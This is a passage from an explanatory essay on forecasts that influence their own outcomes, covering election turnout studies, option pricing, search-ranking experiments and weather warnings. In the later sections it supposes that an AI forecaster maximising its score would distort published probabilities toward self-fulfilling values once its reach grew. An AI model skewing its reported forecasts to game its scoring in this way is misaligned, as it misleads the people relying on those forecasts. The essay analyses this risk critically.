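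The researchers then ran a voting game with 1,171 people. Players started with $15, and in each of five rounds they joined a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a vote share and a probability of winning, both varied at random. A probability 20 points from 50% reduced voting by 3.4%, and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9%.

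Changes in vote share had no detectable effect, although the estimated effect per point was similar to that of probability (0.13 versus 0.17). But a candidate who is five points above even in vote share is 37 points above even in probability of winning. On these estimates, publishing such a poll as a probability would cut voting by about 6%, compared with less than 1% if it were published as a vote share.

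Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. In the game, there was no sign that forecasts discouraged the leading side more than the trailing side. If both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, the vote shares don't change, and the feedback strength for the result is zero. A forecast changes the result only if it reaches or discourages a larger share of one side's supporters. That may have happened in 2016, since the forecasting sites' audience leaned left.

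For a rough estimate of how large the effect could be, suppose an election would otherwise be tied, a fifth of likely voters follow the forecasts, two-thirds of those support the candidate said to be ahead, and they react as the players did. A forecast of 90% then lowers the favourite's vote share by about a quarter of a point compared with a forecast of 50%. If the result has a standard deviation of two points, the favourite's chance of winning falls by nearly five points. Dividing that fall by the 40-point difference between the forecasts gives a feedback strength of about −0.12. With feedback of that strength, a score-maximiser in the 60% example would forecast 59%.

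The same shift changes the margin between the candidates by about half a point. Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so a shift this small could have reversed the result in Michigan but not in the other two states.

### The dispute over turnout

Silver attacked the paper when it came out and said it should never have been published. His main objection was that the experiments found people underconfident, not overconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the dispute in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and said he couldn't see where Silver got this. The first experiment gives Silver some support, since people who saw an 87% chance put the candidate's likelihood of winning at about 70%, but they also greatly overestimated the margin. As the political scientist Matt Grossmann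 pointed out in the exchange, the two errors are compatible, and if people decide whether to vote by how close the race feels, the error about the margin is the one that affects turnout.

Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen raised a better objection. They had also found that probabilities give people more extreme beliefs than margins do, but no significant effect on whether people intended to vote, even after pooling 854 people from four studies. Westwood and colleagues replied that it is easy to say you will vote. In their own first experiment, 93% of people said they would, which left almost no room for an effect, and they found one only when voting cost money. Urminsky added that people misjudge the margin least in close races, where a few lost votes could matter.

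Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's null result was too noisy to be strong evidence, and he generally doubts that small interventions have large effects on behaviour. He concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts can swing an election. Westwood and colleagues claim less than their critics suggest. They write in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* that their work can't definitively show whether forecasts were decisive in 2016.

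Evidence from real elections is stronger on turnout than on results. Some French overseas territories voted after the media had published exit polls from the mainland, until a reform changed the timetable. Rebecca Morton and colleagues compared elections before and after the reform in a 2015 study, and Westwood and colleagues put the fall in turnout from knowing the exit polls at 12 percentage points. Morton's team also found a bandwagon effect, in which those who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner. But an exit poll comes close to announcing the result. These territories also contain only a small part of the French electorate, so even this large reaction could barely affect who became president.

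In field experiments in the United States, telling people by telephone that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered, but sending the same message on postcards had no detectable effect. None of these studies measured the bandwagon slope directly, so the 0.2 in the earlier polling example remains an illustration. For a single published forecast in a national election, the evidence is consistent with a feedback strength from about −0.1 to 0.1.

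### Option prices and the Black-Scholes formula

Markets provide the best-known case of a theory that changed what it described. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. The Black-Scholes formula, published in 1973, calculates what an option should cost from the share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price fluctuates.

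The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year, and the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied what happened there in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003). Market prices often differed widely from the formula's at first, but they then moved closer to it, and for about a decade the formula fitted well. Fischer Black, one of its inventors, sold printed sheets of theoretical prices that traders carried on the exchange floor. A trader could look for options that were cheap by the formula, buy them, and offset the risk by trading the shares. This buying pushed the options' prices up towards the printed figures.

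MacKenzie and Millo argue that the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula succeeded because traders used it and because markets changed to fit its assumptions, for example as trading became cheaper. After the stock market crash of October 1987, prices moved away from the formula again. Options that protect against a large fall became more expensive than it implied and have remained so, although traders still know and use the formula.

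The feedback was clearly positive, but its strength can't be measured from this history. Prices moved towards the formula over several years in which much else changed, and they may have done so partly because the formula was already a good guide. Their departure from it after 1987 shows that its influence had limits. If one of Black's sheets had contained a misprint, traders who relied on it would have lost money to those who calculated correctly, and their losses would have helped to correct the price. A false forecast of a bank run meets no such resistance, because depositors who believe it and withdraw early are the ones who get their money back.

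### An accidental misprint

On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight accidentally came close to running the misprint experiment when its live forecast drew faulty conclusions from partial counts. At about 8:15 p.m., it gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Republican odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues cite financial experts who thought the rise in yields was unlikely to be noise, since little else was happening and the only open market was in Britain, where it was one in the morning.

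The mistake probably moved two markets, but it could hardly have changed the House result, because most people had already voted. The forecast's feedback strength was therefore near zero for the election and above zero for the betting price. Dividing the rise in PredictIt's odds by the rise in the forecast would overstate the feedback strength for the betting price, since some traders were probably reacting to the same early counts that raised the forecast.

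### A trusted investor whose warning defeats itself

In *Capital Markets and Oracles* (2026), the legal scholar Saul Levmore considers a single influential forecaster, with the investor Warren Buffett as his main example. If Buffett buys a share at $30, his own purchases might raise the price to $33, and people who copy him raise it further. His judgement is self-fulfilling for a while, but the price falls back if the company's earnings then disappoint.

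A warning can work in the opposite direction. Suppose Buffett avoids private equity (funds that invest in companies whose shares aren't publicly traded) because he thinks it is overvalued. His followers take their money out, so the funds can afford fewer investments. Levmore assumes the funds can rank their opportunities, so they keep the best ones and drop the rest.

For example, a fund might have ten equally sized investments available that return 20%, 18%, 16% and so on down to 2%. With enough money for all ten, it earns 11% on average. If an investor warns that the fund will earn less than 12%, and half the money leaves in response, the fund keeps the five best investments and earns 16%. The warning is right when the investor makes it but wrong a few years later.

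Levmore doesn't measure this effect and doubts that anyone can, since too many other things affect returns. He also distinguishes it from the ordinary decline in returns when an industry attracts too much money, which can happen without a forecast. His argument does show that the direction of the feedback can depend on when it is measured. The warning lowers the value of existing funds at first, which looks self-fulfilling, and raises returns later, which looks self-defeating, so a six-month study and a six-year study could reach opposite conclusions.

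Levmore also notes that people who see the higher returns may decide Buffett was wrong and stop trusting him, although his warning was sound when he gave it. He concludes that the only way to test such a forecaster properly is with predictions that nobody hears, or with natural events that would have happened anyway. This is the condition of causal isolation, but he requires it for judging skill rather than as a safeguard against a predictor's goals.

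### Prediction markets and AI forecasters

Prediction markets publish probabilities that anyone can change by placing a bet, and the people who control an event can see them. At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said he had been following a market on which words the company would use, and he recited several of them. Bets that those words would be said paid out because he had seen the market. This kind of feedback determines the outcome when the person in control is watching and chooses to act, and has no effect otherwise, so an average strength would describe neither case.

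Worries that forecasts sway voters go back at least to the early twentieth century, when American newspapers reported accusations that political supporters were manipulating betting odds to create a bandwagon. The odds may well have changed a few votes, but the accusations don't show that they did.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how strongly AI forecasts affect what they predict. The bets reported for the systems trained on resolved questions were simulated, so they moved no prices. If many traders used such a system with real money, its forecasts would influence the market price, which people would also read as a forecast.

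### How far a platform can move its users

Online platforms are easier to study, because they change their predictions constantly and record what users do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for them. Performative power is how far a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its predictions. In symbols,

P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

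Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the firm switched to predictor f, and dist is a distance the investigator chooses, such as the difference in hours spent watching videos. The average is over all users, and the maximum is over the changes the firm could make. Since P is a maximum, measuring the effect of any one change gives a lower bound on P.

Feedback strength is a slope, while performative power, P, measures how far a firm can move its users, which limits how much it can gain by steering them. If no available change can move users far, the data after any change will look much like today's, so steering can't make users much easier to predict. The gain from steering is at most a constant times P, where the constant depends on how sharply the error responds to a change in the data. A firm with no performative power can do no better than ordinary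 learning from past records.

They also built a simple model in which people take on some burden to change their behaviour and get a favourable prediction. For instance, a video maker might change the length of their videos to rank higher. A monopoly has the most performative power, because people will accept a burden as great as the service is worth to them. Its power increases if it can tailor its predictions to individuals. If two firms offer identical services, performative power falls to zero, since users leave whichever firm demands more of them.

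This result gives some hope that competition will keep predictors harmless, but it assumes that users can leave. A depositor who cancels a newspaper subscription can still lose money in a bank run that the newspaper's other readers start.

### Swapping search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power in the field. The title comes from MacKenzie, who described financial models as engines that change markets instead of cameras that record them. A search engine's ranking is in effect a forecast of which links people will want, and the researchers tested how far the ranking itself determines what people click.

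The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each new search, it randomly picked an arrangement, such as leaving the page alone, swapping two results, or hiding advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and early testers gave no sign of noticing it. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded clicks from 85 participants during their normal browsing. After the researchers removed each person's first four days and any clicks they couldn't classify, 45,625 clicks remained, nearly 99% of them on Google.

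The first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it to second place, it received 24%. When the extension moved it to third place, its share fell by 27 points, a loss of more than half its clicks. For searches that normally showed a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was both moved down and shown below advertisements and boxes.

In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks on average. The rankings were therefore close to performatively stable, and a search engine that checked its ranking against clicks would find support for almost any order it chose. But the result Google ranked first received more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved one of them there. So clicks depend on both people's preferences and the ranking, and the experiment separates the two effects because it changed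 only the ranking.

These 19 lost points are a lower bound on performative power, but they don't measure how steeply clicks respond to a change in the forecast. Raising a link's predicted appeal slightly has no effect until the link overtakes the one above it, and then a large share of the clicks moves at once. The average feedback could therefore look modest even if the feedback was very steep where links swap places.

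The participants were people whom the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so they don't represent all users. But the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain, in its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sketch what such losses could mean for a rival shopping site. Google can influence about 30% of the site's traffic if 80% of its search visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive when the site ranks first or second, and a demotion removes on average about 53% of those clicks. Some of these inputs are assumptions, but the calculation shows that control over a page matters only in proportion to how many people use it.

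### When nobody acts on the prediction

Predictions about people can also have very little effect. Wisconsin's schools use a system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues found in 2023 that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

A warning on a teacher's screen changes nothing unless somebody has the time and money to help. A search engine's forecast directly determines what appears on the page, so it takes effect without anyone having to act on it.

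### Weather as the comparison

Storm forecasts reduce the harm storms do, though they can't change the storms themselves. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes before and after the weather service installed Doppler radar in the 1990s. The share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and the average notice from about five minutes to nine and a half. Expected deaths were 45% lower after the radar was installed, and expected injuries were 40% lower.

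The economists Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik studied spending on American hurricanes since 2005. Forecasts of stronger winds led people to spend more on protection before landfall. When forecasters underestimated the winds, damage and rebuilding costs were higher. This is close to a natural version of the misprint test, because the error was in the forecast and the storm was the same.

Neither study can be used to calculate a feedback strength, because the forecasts were of wind and tornadoes, while the outcomes were measured in deaths and dollars. Calculating one would require a published forecast of deaths. A system trained to predict death tolls, and scored on them, could affect its own target, even if it used the same atmospheric model as a system that predicted the storm.

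| Forecast and target | Best evidence | What it implies about feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share and the election result | Voting game of Westwood and colleagues | No detectable effect on turnout |
| Chance of winning and the election result | The same game, with assumptions about who reads forecasts | Perhaps −0.1; zero if both sides react alike |
| Formula and option prices | History of the Chicago exchange | Positive for about a decade, then weaker; no number possible |
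| Trusted investor's warning and later returns | Levmore's argument | May change sign over time; unmeasured |
| Search ranking and clicks | Randomised swaps by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | At least 19 points for one place; comes in jumps |
| Dropout risk and graduation | Evaluation in Wisconsin | Small, possibly zero |
| Storm forecast and the storm | Physics | Zero |
| Storm forecast and deaths | Tornadoes before and after radar | Strongly negative; no slope |

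### What makes feedback stronger

In the table, feedback is strongest where the forecast decides what people see or warns them of a danger they can quickly avoid. It is weakest where the forecast is one of many influences on people and acting on it takes effort. Defenders of the existence proofs can therefore cite more than forecasts of comets and rainfall. A predictor whose figures reach only a few readers, who weigh them against other evidence, has almost no effect on what it predicts, even in politics.

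Reach is the most obvious thing that can change the feedback strength. Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a monopoly forecaster would affect the economy differently from several competing ones. Suppose 2% of the people who can influence an event read a certain forecaster, and the feedback strength is 0.03. If 40% of them come to read it and each reacts as the first readers did, the strength rises to 0.6. In the 60% example, a score-maximiser would forecast 60.3% at the lower strength, and no realistic check would find the distortion. At the higher strength it would forecast 100%. The system and its scoring rule would be the same, so its honest record from when it had few readers would be no guide to its behaviour after its readership grew.

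Trust works in a similar way, and a forecaster earns it by being right. Simmons and Sutter found in a later study that tornadoes kill more people in areas where the weather service has issued more false alarms, which suggests that people there take warnings less seriously. An accurate AI forecaster would gain influence as its record grew. But that record would come mostly from years when the forecaster had little influence, and people would come to rely on it in conditions the record didn't cover. Levmore's example shows a partial limit on this influence, because a forecaster whose warnings keep defeating themselves may lose its followers, but one whose predictions fulfil themselves would not lose them this way.

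Acting on forecasts automatically removes the hesitation that weakened the effect in Wisconsin. If a bank's software sets interest rates directly from a risk score, every change in the score changes the rate.

Many users of one model can have the same effect as one forecaster with many readers, but the effect is easier to miss. If forty newspapers each reach 1% of depositors, an experimenter who changes one newspaper's forecast will find hardly any effect on the banks. But if all forty get their forecasts from the same model, an error in the model changes every newspaper's forecast at once. In the theory of Hardt and colleagues, competition reduces a forecaster's influence. Competition among these newspapers doesn't reduce the model's influence, because a reader who switches newspapers gets the same forecast.

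Small experiments can also mislead when people react to each other. The search study assumes that one search doesn't affect the next, and the theorem that turns an effect on individuals into a figure for performative power assumes that users don't affect one another. Those assumptions are reasonable for clicks. But if a researcher sent an alarming forecast to a random 1% of a bank's depositors, they would have little reason to expect a run, because the other depositors hadn't seen it. If all the depositors saw the forecast and knew that the others had too, many more would withdraw. The experiment could therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a public forecast.

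Even a dominant forecaster who slightly varied the published figure would learn only how the outcome responds to forecasts near the current one. In the earlier bank-run example, small variations around a forecast of 10% would suggest moderate feedback and a stable bank, but would not reveal that a forecast above 60% would climb towards 90%.
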